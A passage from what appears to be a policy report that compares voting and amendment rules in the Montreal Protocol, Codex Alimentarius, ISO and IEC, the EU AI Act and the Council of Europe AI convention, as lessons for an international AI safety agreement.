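Gallagher treats the change as a concession to developing countries, but industrialised countries also had good reason to accept it. They were due to phase out CFCs first, which would leave nearly all remaining consumption in the developing world. The old condition would then have worked against them. Developing countries now make up roughly three quarters of the parties, enough to win a two-thirds vote alone. The double majority protects the industrialised minority however membership and consumption change. It also applies to decisions about the fund, so recipients cannot outvote donors on how much to pay.

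Neither group can impose an adjustment on the other, and no single country, including the United States and China, has a veto. An AI agreement that used a double majority might divide states into different groups.

### Seven rounds of adjustments

The Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists seven rounds: in 1990, 1992, 1995, 1997, 1999 and 2007, and at the thirtieth meeting, which took place in 2018. These are the largest changes to the timetable:

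| Adopted | Chemical and countries | Previous control | New control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | CFCs, industrialised | Halve by 1998–99 | End by 2000 |
| 1990 | Halons, industrialised | Freeze from 1992 | End by 2000 |
| 1992 | CFCs, industrialised | End by 2000 | End by 1996 |
| 1992 | Halons, industrialised | End by 2000 | End by 1994 |
| 1995 | Methyl bromide, industrialised | Freeze from 1995 | End by 2010 |
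| 1997 | Methyl bromide, industrialised | End by 2010 | End by 2005 |
| 1997 | Methyl bromide, developing | Freeze from 2002 | End by 2015 |
| 2007 | HCFCs, developing | End by 2040 | End by 2030, except for some servicing |

HCFCs are less harmful substitutes for CFCs. Most of these deadlines have exemptions for uses that the parties consider essential or critical.

Other changes were smaller. In 1995 the parties lowered the ceiling on industrialised countries' HCFC consumption, which is based mainly on past CFC use, from 3.1% to 2.8% (*Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*). In 1999 they reduced the amounts that industrialised countries could still produce for developing ones. In 2018 they loosened the rules slightly, allowing small quantities of HCFCs for uses such as servicing existing fire-fighting equipment.

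Adjustments have generally taken eight to ten months to become binding. The parties adopted one round on 25 November 1992, and it entered into force on 22 September 1993. The next round, adopted on 7 December 1995, entered into force on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996).

The London meeting allows a direct comparison of the two procedures. On 29 June 1990 the same governments adopted an adjustment that tightened the timetable for CFCs and halons and an amendment that added other chemicals, such as carbon tetrachloride. The adjustment bound every party from March 1991. The amendment entered into force on 10 August 1992, and only 65 parties had ratified it by the end of July 1993, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993). By September 1999, 34 of the protocol's 170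 parties had still not accepted the amendment, going by figures in DeSombre's *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (2000).

### The Kigali Amendment

The most recent amendment concerns hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs and HCFCs in cooling equipment. HFCs do not deplete the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) describes seven years of negotiations that ended after an all-night session in Rwanda on 15 October 2016. The amendment entered into force on 1 January 2019. Industrialised countries must cut HFCs by 85% by 2036, and developing countries by 80% or 85% in the 2040s.

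Ten years after its adoption, the amendment still does not bind every party, whereas an adjustment would have bound them all in less than a year. In November 2026, 176 of the 198 parties had ratified the amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), and the other 22 included Algeria, Libya and Sudan. The United States took six years to ratify it.

But explicit acceptance caused only part of the delay, since governments took seven years to agree on the text. The amendment has worked fairly well despite its gaps. Almost all parties have met their first targets, and world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023. Now that HFCs are on the treaty's lists, the parties can tighten the timetable by adjustment, but the adjustment would bind only the states that have accepted the amendment.

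### Has anyone ever voted?

The parties adopted the 1990 adjustments by consensus, and they seem never to have put a later one to a vote. The threat of a vote may produce the consensus, because a government that expects to lose bargains for concessions and then does not object to the text. But the parties might also have reached consensus without any threat, either because they wanted much the same thing or because they dislike voting.

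The record of 1990 is only weak evidence that the threat of a vote had an effect. Thirteen governments, including those of West Germany, Canada and Australia, declared that they would end their use of CFCs by 1997. The European Commission joined their declaration and said it had "reluctantly accepted" a programme it considered too slow. The parties nevertheless settled on 2000, so the more ambitious side gave way. It may have lacked the votes. Even if the other eight members of the European Community had voted with the thirteen, they would have had only 21 of the 36 votes required.

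However, the 1990 text also committed the parties to a review in 1992 "with the objective of accelerating the reduction schedule". At that review they moved the deadline to 1996, a year earlier than the thirteen governments had sought. Ambitious governments give up less by compromising if they can reopen the question two years later and the result will bind everyone within months.

Governments have also put off other decisions rather than vote on them. In November 2003 they deadlocked over exemptions for methyl bromide, a pesticide, and called an extra meeting for the following March. The Ozone Secretariat reports that their November 2026 meeting ended without a decision on proposals about atmospheric monitoring and strengthening the treaty's institutions. The rules of procedure would have allowed governments to decide such questions by a two-thirds vote. The threat of a vote may still discourage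 a lone objector, but these cases suggest that the parties rarely intend to hold one.

### Substitutes, trade, money and science

The treaty also had advantages unrelated to its voting rule, above all the small number of companies and chemicals involved. It originally covered five CFCs and three halons, and some of the main producers also developed the substitutes. DeSombre explains that American companies expected strict rules at home and wanted their foreign competitors to face the same ones. Those with substitutes to sell also stood to gain from a worldwide ban. DuPont, the leading CFC manufacturer, called for international controls during the original negotiations.

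Self-interest also made agreement easier for governments. Sunstein (2019), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, argues that cutting these chemicals was worthwhile for the United States even if it acted alone. In Maggi and Morelli's terms, such a country gained more than it lost by taking part, so a majority seldom had to force any country to act against its interests.

These interests also changed quickly. Benedick (2005), the chief American negotiator, recalls that the European Community was the main opponent of controls before 1987, and that opponents claimed alternatives did not exist or cost too much. By 1990 the Community wanted to move faster than the agreed timetable. This change matters because a two-thirds rule cannot overcome widespread opposition.

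Scientific advice helped change governments' minds. The protocol requires governments to base adjustments on regular assessments by expert panels. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2010), the report behind the 1990 changes drew on the work of more than 500 scientists and other experts. It gave governments a common account of the damage and the available alternatives before they began to bargain.

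Trade restrictions made it costly to stay outside the treaty. Parties had to stop importing the original chemicals from non-parties in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. The London Amendment applied the restrictions to each chemical separately, so a state that refuses controls on one counts as a non-party for that chemical. The restrictions also make it less attractive to leave after losing a vote. For HFCs, the ban on trade with non-parties begins only in 2033, which may help explain why some governments have been slow to ratify.

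Adjustments bind the poorest parties, but on the understanding that richer ones will pay. The Multilateral Fund covers developing countries' agreed extra costs of complying. In 2023 the parties gave it nearly $1 billion for three years, the largest amount so far, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). allAfrica reported that they agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, although an expert panel had estimated the need at $1.23 to $1.69 billion. A developing country can also notify the secretariat that it cannot comply because it has received too little money or technology. The parties then cannot use the non-compliance procedure against it until they have considered its case.

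These factors probably explain why governments wanted strict limits and why so many joined better than the voting rule does. They do not explain the difference between the two London texts, because both had the same science, trade policy and fund behind them. The binding adjustment procedure made the agreed limits apply to everyone sooner.

The strength of adjustments still depended heavily on substitutes. Farmers injected methyl bromide into soil before planting and had no comparable replacement. The parties used the same procedure as for CFCs to set a 2005 phase-out deadline for industrialised countries, but they allowed exemptions for "critical uses". The United States asked to exempt about 10,000 tonnes for 2005 and was allowed 8,942.

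### An American court and the parties' decisions

That exemption led to a lawsuit over what the parties' agreements mean in domestic law. At the extra meeting in March 2004, the parties decided that 7,659 of the 8,942 tonnes could come from new production and the rest from stocks. They also said that governments should consider available stocks when authorising use. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) permitted all of the new production, although existing stocks seemed to be at least as large as the whole exemption. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued.

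The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled against the group in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006). It held that the parties' decisions were international political commitments rather than "law" that American courts could enforce. The protocol provided that the parties would agree on critical uses later, which the court called an "agreement to agree". The judges reasoned that if these later decisions were law, Congress would have either delegated lawmaking to an international body or allowed changes to a treaty without the Senate's consent, and that both would raise serious constitutional problems.

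The ruling did not cover adjustments. Both sides accepted that the exemption decisions were not adjustments, and the Clean Air Act defines the protocol to include "adjustments adopted by the Parties". But the court's concern seems to apply to adjustments too, since under that definition a vote at an international meeting could change the content of an American statute.

Lawyers disagree about how much weight this concern deserves. A note in the American Journal of International Law, *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2007), treats the constitutional remarks as dicta, comments that do not bind later courts. Cotter (2008) argues that the holding itself violates the separation of powers.

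The United States had been inconsistent about binding majorities before the case. Gallagher recalls that President Reagan objected in 1982 to a law of the sea treaty partly because a majority could amend it without the Senate's consent. Yet the Senate approved the Montreal Protocol six years later, and its adjustment clause seems to have attracted little attention.

Congress has since limited the effect of adjustments on one chemical. In 1998 it told the EPA to phase out methyl bromide on a schedule "not more stringent than" the protocol's schedule as it stood on 21 October of that year. If the parties had tightened the schedule again, the United States would have had a new international obligation that the EPA could not carry out under this provision. Congress could do the same with AI testing standards, leaving American developers under the old rules after other governments had voted for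 stricter ones.

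## Narrow majorities on voluntary standards: Codex Alimentarius and ISO

The parties to the Montreal Protocol can bind a government that they have outvoted, but they seem never to have done so. By contrast, the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets voluntary international food standards, has adopted some of them by margins as thin as two votes. Few bodies make it so easy to pass a technical text over strong opposition, so the Commission's record is a good test of whether an easier vote produces a stronger standard.

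### How a voluntary limit gets legal weight

The Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), a United Nations agency, and the WHO set up the Codex Alimentarius Commission in 1963, and nearly every country belongs to it. Its standards cover hygiene, labelling, additives, and residues of pesticides and veterinary drugs. For a veterinary drug, a joint committee of scientists first estimates how much residue people can safely eat. A committee of governments then proposes maximum limits, collects comments, and sends the text to the full commission for a final decision.

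Under the Codex Alimentarius Commission's rules of procedure, members must now make "every effort" to reach consensus. If they fail, a simple majority of the votes cast is enough, not counting abstentions.

For decades, losing such a vote had little effect on a government, because each government told the Codex secretariat which standards it accepted. The WTO's agreement on food safety and on animal and plant health changed this in January 1995. It requires governments to base their food safety rules on international standards where these exist, and it names Codex as a source of them. Under trade law, a national rule that conforms to a Codex standard is presumed legal. A government can set a stricter rule, but it may have to defend that rule with a risk assessment.

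A Codex drug limit, which sets how much residue meat may contain, therefore mainly puts pressure on countries with stricter rules, such as a complete ban on the drug. On the earlier scale from 0 to 10, the limit works more like a level above which a state has to justify its rules than like the minimum for every state that most supporters of an AI safety agreement want.

### Growth hormones, 1995

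The European Community had banned growth hormones in cattle since 1988, and it barred imports of meat from treated animals. The United States and other exporters wanted Codex to set limits for five of these hormones, which the scientific committee had judged safe when farmers used them properly.

The Codex Alimentarius Commission met six months after the new trade rules took effect. According to its report of the session, Spain, speaking for the EU countries, asked for a delay until after a scientific conference later that year. The motion failed 28 to 31, with 5 abstentions. At the request of the United States, members then voted by secret ballot and adopted the limits 33 to 29, with 7 abstentions. If two of the 33 had switched sides, the vote would have been tied.

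The European Community's observer said the result cast doubt on the value of Codex work and warned that the Community might rethink its participation. Several EU governments immediately distanced themselves from the warning. The Community stayed and became a full member in 2003.

The European Community did not change its law. In October 1995 a British minister told Parliament that Codex limits were not binding and that the hormone ban also applied to imports (Hansard (1995)). The United States and Canada challenged the ban at the WTO, where a first panel ruled in effect that national rules had to conform to Codex standards.

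In January 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body rejected that reading. It held that a government can base a rule on a standard while adopting only some of the standard's elements, and that the panel's interpretation would have turned recommendations into binding norms. It also held that governments had an "autonomous right" to choose a higher level of protection. But a stricter rule still needed a risk assessment, and the Europeans lost because theirs was inadequate.

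They might well have lost without the Codex vote. The Codex Alimentarius Commission's report for 1997 notes that a WTO representative told the commission that governments could have to justify their rules even where no Codex text existed. The scientific committee's findings would also have been available as evidence even if governments had not voted on them.

From 1999 the United States and Canada imposed retaliatory tariffs on European goods, worth about US$117 million and C$11 million a year. The EU put up with them for about a decade. In 2009 it reached a settlement with the United States that gave exporters a larger quota for beef from untreated cattle, and the ban stayed in force.

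### A duty to seek consensus

European governments sometimes won these votes. In 1997 a standard they supported for natural mineral water passed by 33 votes to 31, with 10 abstentions. The standard prohibited antimicrobial treatment, and the United States considered this prohibition a danger to public health and a barrier to trade. The American delegation said it could not support the decision, and fifteen other delegations recorded reservations. The United States still regulates mineral water under its own definition.

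Both sides had now lost a close vote on texts that had taken on new importance in trade disputes. FAO's legal counsel told governments they could either keep the simple majority but work harder for consensus, or require a two-thirds majority. Many delegations favoured two thirds, according to the Codex Alimentarius Commission's account of a later committee meeting. Australia objected that this would make it harder to adopt new standards and revise old ones.

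The Codex Alimentarius Commission kept its voting threshold. In 1999 it added to its rules a duty to seek consensus, while India, China and Malaysia still argued for a two-thirds majority. In 2003 it voted 87 to 1 to clarify the rules, because some governments read them as letting any single member force a vote at any time.

The new approach could leave a standard undecided for years, as happened with bovine somatotropin, a hormone that raises milk production in cows. The commission had postponed a decision on it by 33 votes to 31 in 1995, and by 38 to 21 in 1997. In 1999 the United States still thought the science justified adoption, but proposed shelving the text until consensus seemed possible (Codex Alimentarius Commission (1999)). It may also have expected to lose another vote. The text was still shelved in 2012, seventeen years after it had first reached the final step.

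### Ractopamine, 2012

Ractopamine makes pigs and cattle leaner. The commission could not agree on limits for it in 2010, and a group of eleven members then failed to find a compromise. In July 2012 Ghana asked for a vote.

The US Department of Agriculture's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012) lists three votes: 92 to 41 to keep the voting secret, 68 to 64 to proceed to a decision, and 69 to 67 to adopt the limits on a veterinary growth-promoting drug. Seven members abstained on adoption, according to WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug*. One switched vote would have produced a tie. The EU requested secrecy this time, though a European observer had called secret voting regrettable in 1995.

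The United States welcomed the limits but said that voting on standards should be "a rare exception". The Council of the European Union's *Follow up to the adoption of a standard setting maximum residual levels* (2012), a draft of European governments' joint response, supports keeping the EU's ban and argues that slim majorities undermine the credibility and universal acceptance of standards. It suggests suspending texts that lack consensus, and some governments wanted to require a large majority for any unavoidable vote. It also sets out plans to lobby other countries earlier, so the EU was preparing to stay in Codex and win the next dispute.

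China, India and Russia had also opposed the limits (Council of the European Union, *Ractopamine*, 2012). Within months Russia began demanding ractopamine-free meat, and American beef and pork lost that market in early 2013. China kept its ban, and although the United States had won the vote, several of the largest American pork producers had stopped using the drug by 2020 so that they could sell to China.

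Even the United States, which was on the winning side, did not apply the standard at home. American law allowed 30 parts per billion in beef and 50 in pork, while the Codex limit for muscle was 10, according to Food Safety News' *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork*. The limit did have some effect on Taiwan's government, which was undecided. Later that month, under American pressure and despite public protest, Taiwan's legislature allowed beef with up to 10 parts per billion.

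### Back to voting, and back again

The duty to seek consensus did not end narrow or contested votes. In November 2023 the commission considered residue limits for zilpaterol, another growth promoter. Leprêtre (2024), a food standards specialist, describes nearly unanimous agreement that the scientific assessment was sound, but members disagreed about whether to endorse such drugs. Britain, with support from China, proposed a footnote saying that countries should trade meat from treated animals only by mutual agreement. The legal offices of FAO and the WHO generally advised against such footnotes, and other members feared that it would create "second class standards". The commission adopted the limits by 88 votes to 49, with 11 abstentions.

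At the July 2026 session, the Codex commission adopted its new standards without a vote and recorded the objections as reservations. *Codex Alimentarius*, from Tomorrow's Food and Feed, mentions one formal ballot, on whether Spain or South Korea should host the committee on fish.

Codex has normally adopted strict, numerical rules by consensus. At the 2012 session that split over ractopamine, members also adopted more than 270 limits for 19 pesticides and over 150 provisions on food additives. They needed a vote only where a large group of governments rejected the product itself.

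### The higher threshold at ISO and IEC

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) also publish voluntary standards. Their members are national standards bodies, one per country, which may be government agencies, as in China, or private organisations, as in the United States. Experts from companies do much of the drafting.

A technical committee first seeks consensus, which the two organisations define as the absence of sustained opposition on important points rather than unanimity. The draft standard then passes if at least two thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes, including those from other national bodies, are negative. Participating members are the countries that have signed up to work on the committee. Abstentions and negative votes without technical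 reasons don't count.

If only participating members vote, the second test is stricter because it requires 75% in favour. In the five-state example, a proposal can pass with one objector, as it can under the IMO's two-thirds rule.

None of the contested Codex texts would have passed under this rule, if every voter counted as a participating member.

| Codex text | For | Against | In favour | Two thirds in favour? | At most a quarter against? |
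|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth hormones, 1995 | 33 | 29 | 53% | No | No |
| Mineral water, 1997 | 33 | 31 | 52% | No | No |
| Food inspection guidelines, 1997 | 46 | 16 | 74% | Yes | No, by one vote |
| Ractopamine, 2012 | 69 | 67 | 51% | No | No |
| Zilpaterol, 2023 | 88 | 49 | 64% | No | No |

A higher threshold can also improve a text by forcing its sponsors to bargain. In September 2007 Microsoft's document format, Office Open XML, failed both tests in ISO and IEC's joint committee on information technology. Seventeen of 32 participating members supported it, and 18 of all 69 votes were negative. After revisions, it passed in March 2008 with 24 of 32 in favour and 10 of 71 against. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed without success. The rule did not prevent lobbying. Several countries became participating members shortly before the first ballot, and critics accused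 Microsoft of packing national committees with its business partners.

### A standard for managing AI

In 2017 the same joint committee set up a subcommittee on AI, SC 42, in which about forty countries participate. Its best-known product is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, which sets requirements for how organisations manage the AI systems they develop or use. Organisations must assess risks and effects on people, assign responsibility, monitor their systems, audit themselves and correct problems. An annex lists 38 controls, and an organisation can leave some out if it explains why.

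The standard does not limit a model's capabilities or specify tests it must pass before release. Even a reckless developer could meet much of it by documenting its decisions. The high approval threshold may have contributed to this, but ISO's management standards for quality and information security take the same form, and in 2023 there was little agreement on which tests to require.

ISO projects normally run for 18, 24 or 36 months. National bodies vote on the full draft for twelve weeks and, if they need a second ballot, on the final text for eight. SC 42 began drafting ISO/IEC 42001 before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. ISO reviews each standard at least every five years, so members must decide by about the end of 2028 whether to confirm, revise or withdraw this one. If they waited until then to begin a revision, the new edition would appear between mid-2030 and the end of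 2031. They can start sooner. They can also publish a provisional specification by simple majority, but must later convert it into a standard or withdraw it.

The ISO and IEC rules do not oblige anyone to follow the standards they produce. Companies adopt ISO/IEC 42001 because customers ask for it, and private auditors certify them. Amazon's cloud division obtained a certificate in November 2024 and Anthropic in January 2025. A contract can make the standard binding on a supplier, and a law can refer to it. In 2024, Colorado's legislature passed a law that named the standard as one benchmark for companies' risk management, but later postponed the law. European law gives similar weight to separate harmonised standards.

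World trade law gives less support to international AI standards than to food standards. The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade directs governments to base product regulations on international standards, but it covers only goods, and most people use advanced AI models as an online service.

### When a narrow win costs compliance

Most of the outvoted governments in the Codex disputes had bans in place before the vote, so the standard adopted by a narrow majority failed to gain their compliance rather than losing it. For comparison, governments never adopted a Codex limit for bovine somatotropin, and the EU banned its use on European farms anyway. The comparison is rough, because the EU still admits dairy products from treated cows.

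Some majority decisions meet no such resistance. At the 1995 session, members ended debate by majority and assigned the number 407a to a thickener made from seaweed, although Chile objected to the procedure. Food companies now print that number on labels, including in the EU, because a shared number is useful to everyone and no country had a reason to keep a different one.

A narrow win causes problems when the outvoted members object to the purpose of a standard, already have their own rules, and control a market that suppliers need. The EU, China and Russia met all three conditions on ractopamine. Neither another vote nor better science could have changed their position, because many of their objections concerned animal welfare and what consumers would accept. Smaller importers without their own policy are more likely to follow the standard, however close the vote was. In the 2023 debate,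 several developing countries said they wanted the zilpaterol limits so that they could check imported meat.

If an AI standard were adopted over the objections of the United States or China, the objecting government would be in the EU's position rather than Taiwan's. The standard could still guide countries that buy AI systems and have no testing rules yet, but it would have the least effect where developers train the most capable models.

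## Two European texts on AI: the EU AI Act and the Council of Europe convention

In May 2024 European governments approved two binding texts on AI. On 17 May the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. On 21 May the Council of the European Union, in which national ministers vote, gave final approval to the AI Act. The Council of Europe is separate from the EU, but all 27 EU states belong to it, so their governments helped to write both texts.

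The AI Act sets detailed duties for companies. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine companies that break the Act's rules on the most capable models. The convention consists mostly of principles and had not entered into force by late October 2026.

### Fifteen states and 65% of the population

The Commission proposes most EU laws, and the elected European Parliament and the Council must then approve the same text. The Council decides by double majority, so at least 55% of states (15 of 27), representing at least 65% of the EU's population, must vote in favour. An abstention counts as a vote against. Any thirteen states can block a law. A smaller group can block it if it includes at least four states and represents more than 35% of the population. The four-state minimum prevents three large countries from blocking a law on their own.

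The condition mattered in late 2023, when Parliament and the Council were negotiating the final text. The hardest question was what to do about general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT, which the Commission's 2021 proposal had barely covered. Parliament wanted binding duties for their developers. In November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper that called for "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, both promising developers, had lobbied against strict rules.

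Germany has about 19% of the EU's population, France 15% and Italy 13%, for a total of 47%. The other 24 states had 53%, well short of the 65% normally needed to pass a law. But the three could not have blocked the law by themselves, because the Council treats a law as passed if fewer than four states oppose it. They needed one more government, and any would have been enough, even Malta's, with about 0.1% of the population.

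Because the three governments were close to a blocking minority, the others had good reason to compromise. Under the deal of December 2023, developers of general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of the training data, with some exceptions for openly released models. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also test it, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. These duties are legally binding, but developers can point to a code of practice to show that they comply, which gave the three governments part of what they wanted.

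France kept looking for allies against the text in January 2024, but Germany then accepted it. France and Italy had about 28% of the EU's population between them. To block the text, they would have needed at least two more governments that together represented over 7%, such as Poland and one other. They did not find these allies, and on 2 February the ambassadors of all 27 states endorsed the deal.

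Any one of the three could have held out for self-regulation under unanimity, but under majority voting each had to worry that the others would settle first. This is the best evidence that the voting rule made the Act stricter, though Parliament also helped, since it had refused to accept self-regulation and no law could pass without its consent.

### Changing a threshold without a vote

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. Lawmakers knew this threshold would become outdated, so they let the Commission change it by delegated act, a procedure for amending the less essential parts of a law.

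The Commission consults national experts and adopts the change itself, as a delegated act. The change enters into force after three months unless Parliament or the Council objects, and either of them can extend that period by three months. To object, Parliament needs a majority of all its members, or 361 of 720. The Council needs at least 20 of the 27 states, representing 65% of the population, although 15 states can be enough to pass a law.

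As with tacit acceptance in shipping treaties, the change takes effect unless someone objects, in this case Parliament or the Council. But a government that dislikes the new threshold cannot exempt itself. The wait of three to six months is also shorter than the wait for adjustments to the Montreal Protocol. Governments accepted so much delegation partly because they can take it back. Parliament or the Council can revoke the power at any time, or block its renewal when it comes up every five years.

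The Commission does not seem to have used its power to change the threshold. The figure is still the one negotiators chose in 2023, although developers have since trained dozens of models that exceed it. One reason may be that the Commission can also act on individual models, by designating one below the threshold as a systemic risk or exempting one above it if the developer makes a convincing case. The procedure lets the Commission change which models the duties cover, but new duties for their developers would require a new law.

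### Late standards and the changes of 2026

The rest of the Act depends on a slower process. For "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control medical devices, the law sets general requirements like accuracy and human oversight. It leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards, which the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has listed a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following it meets the matching legal requirement. A company may use another method but must prove that it works.

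Experts first seek consensus on a draft, and national standards bodies then approve it by weighted majority. Unlike ISO's members, these bodies must adopt the result as a national standard and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it.

In May 2023 the Commission asked for the AI standards by April 2025, but the experts missed that deadline. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided that drafts which passed an earlier ballot could skip the final vote. This saves some months at the end of the process, but most of the delay arose while experts were still arguing over drafts. An easier vote could not finish the drafting for them, as was also the case with the code for autonomous ships.

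The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Without standards, companies would have faced legal requirements with no agreed way of meeting them. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed that the rules apply only once standards or other guidance were ready, with a latest date in case they never were. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, both Parliament and the Council rejected this condition and wrote fixed dates into the law. They chose 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. These dates gave companies certainty and were the latest in the Commission's plan.

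Parliament and the Council reached a provisional deal in May 2026. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (Agence Europe, *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*). The Council's vote was a formality because it had promised in a letter of 13 May to accept Parliament's position (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026)). Officials put the text on the agenda as an "A" item, which ministers approve without debate (Council of the European Union, *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026)). Ministers meeting to discuss employment and health approved it on 29 June (Council of the European Union, *Voting result* (2026)). The new law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

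In the law's preamble, the legislators blamed the postponement on the "delayed preparation of standards" and slow work by national authorities (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026)). Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* likewise describes the postponement as a way to give companies the standards before the obligations take effect. The legislators also exempted machinery from the Act's direct application and left the Commission to write equivalent rules under the machinery law.

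They also tightened the Act. After a scandal over Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, they banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a press release on the EU diplomatic service's website, gives December 2026 as the start of the ban on AI systems that "undress" people in photographs. They also gave the Commission's AI Office sole supervision of most AI systems whose developer built the underlying model.

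The original Act took more than three years from proposal to publication, while this revision took eight months. The revision was fast because of the deadline as well as the voting rule. It also shows the risk of easy updating seen in the five-state example, where a majority could loosen a standard already in force. In this case the strict rule would have applied automatically if nobody had acted. Any four governments with over 35% of the population could have kept it by voting against the delay, but evidently no such group wanted to.

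### A treaty shaped by a state with no vote

The Council of Europe began examining a possible AI treaty in 2019 and set up a negotiating committee in 2022. All 46 members had a vote, and the United States, Canada and Japan attended as non-voting observers. In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, Hoxtell (2025) reconstructs the talks largely from interviews and finds that the United States and the European Commission dominated them.

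The Commission, which negotiated for the EU's member states, wanted the AI Act to take shape first, so it slowed the talks until it received a mandate in November 2022. Serious negotiation took only about a year, from spring 2023 to March 2024. A small set of like-minded governments can reach consensus quickly if the text is general enough.

The main dispute was over whether the treaty should cover private companies by default. The Commission wanted it to, with a right for each state to exempt them. The United States wanted the obligations to apply to companies only in states that opted in. The Biden administration had little authority to regulate private AI development without Congress, and its negotiators said they could sign only if coverage of companies was opt-in. Britain, Canada and Japan supported the US position.

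The convention follows the American model, covering public authorities and companies working on their behalf. For all other companies, a state must "address" the risks, but it can choose between applying the treaty's obligations and taking other measures. The Commission did secure a requirement that each state declare which option it has chosen. The declarations listed under *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* in the Treaty Database, a Dutch government register, show how much discretion states have. Norway will apply the treaty's obligations to private companies, the EU will do so through the AI Act, and Ukraine promises only "other appropriate measures".

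The formal voting rule cannot explain this concession. The Council of Europe's statute allows its Committee of Ministers to adopt a treaty by two thirds of the votes cast, which is 31 if all 46 members vote. The EU's 27 members needed only four more votes. They could perhaps have outvoted Britain, and the United States had no vote. But the convention binds only states that ratify it, and the Europeans wanted the United States to join. Germany, France and Spain were among the governments that preferred a treaty with many members to a strict one.

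That preference carried little risk for EU states, which were about to have the AI Act, and a loose treaty would not weaken it. Companies were relaxed too, and Hoxtell notes that their attendance fell considerably after the July 2023 draft. Campaign groups such as AlgorithmWatch argued that most of the risks came from private companies and that a treaty that left them out would be largely symbolic. Governments had shut these groups out of the drafting group, so they had few ways to press the point, but they did help win a requirement for states to assess the effects of AI systems on human rights and democracy.

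On national security, it was the United States that wanted the treaty to apply, partly so that governments with poor human rights records could not join without accepting limits on their security services. EU governments had just insisted on keeping military, defence and national security uses out of the AI Act, and they gave the Commission no mandate to discuss them. The United States gave way. The convention exempts national security activities, on the understanding that they respect international law, and excludes national defence altogether. Majority voting within the EU had not produced stricter rules on national security, because the EU's founding treaties leave it to each state.

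The concession on companies has so far brought an American signature but no ratification, and Hoxtell thought ratification highly unlikely under the Trump administration. By late October 2026 the convention had 21 signatories, according to the Treaty Database: fifteen Council of Europe states from outside the EU, five countries from other regions, and the EU itself. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026, after the European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, as European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports. The treaty enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe member states (Council of Europe). The EU is not a member state, so at least three member states must still ratify, along with one more signatory of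 any kind.

Amending the convention will be harder than adopting it. An amendment approved by the Committee of Ministers enters into force only once every party has accepted it, so any party can veto it by not replying. All the parties must also consent before a country that took no part in the negotiations, such as China, can join.

Hoxtell defends this design on the grounds that the convention contains principles rather than technical rules, so it may not need amending when the technology changes. The Council of Europe's 2001 convention on cybercrime has lasted for over two decades on the same basis, with optional protocols for new subjects. The organisation has also published HUDERIA, a voluntary method for assessing the risks of AI systems, which it can revise without amending the treaty. This is a fair defence of the convention as a statement of rights, but it would not help an agreement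 that had to specify which tests a developer must run this year.

### The two texts compared

| | EU AI Act | Council of Europe convention |
|---|---|---|
| Strictness | Bans, detailed duties for high-risk systems, and testing of the most capable models | Broad principles, with wide choice over how to apply them to companies |
| Binding force | Binds companies directly, in stages since February 2025 | Will bind states that ratify, once it is in force |
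| Coverage | 27 states, and foreign companies that sell there | 21 signatories, including the United States, but one ratification |
| Updating | Three to six months for delegated acts, eight months for the 2026 revision | Every party must accept an amendment |
| Compliance | Fines, regulators and courts | National oversight and a conference of the parties |

The Act is the stronger text in four of the five rows, but the fifth, coverage, is harder to judge. Unlike the Act, the convention could bring in the United States, Britain and Japan as parties. But the Act already reaches American developers through the European market. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) stresses that an EU regulation binds everyone who does business in the EU, including private companies, without further national law. A developer can limit its exposure by keeping a model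 off that market, and a model used only in a company's own laboratories in California would probably escape most of the rules. Neither text currently binds the American or Chinese government.

### How much of the gap comes from the voting rule?

Part of the gap between the two texts would exist under any voting rule. A company cannot ignore the AI Act without risking its access to some 450 million consumers, and the Court of Justice can fine a government that fails to apply EU law. The Council of Europe has a respected court for its human rights convention, but gave it no direct power to enforce the AI treaty. Even if the 46 members had adopted strict rules on companies by majority vote, Britain could have declined to ratify them.

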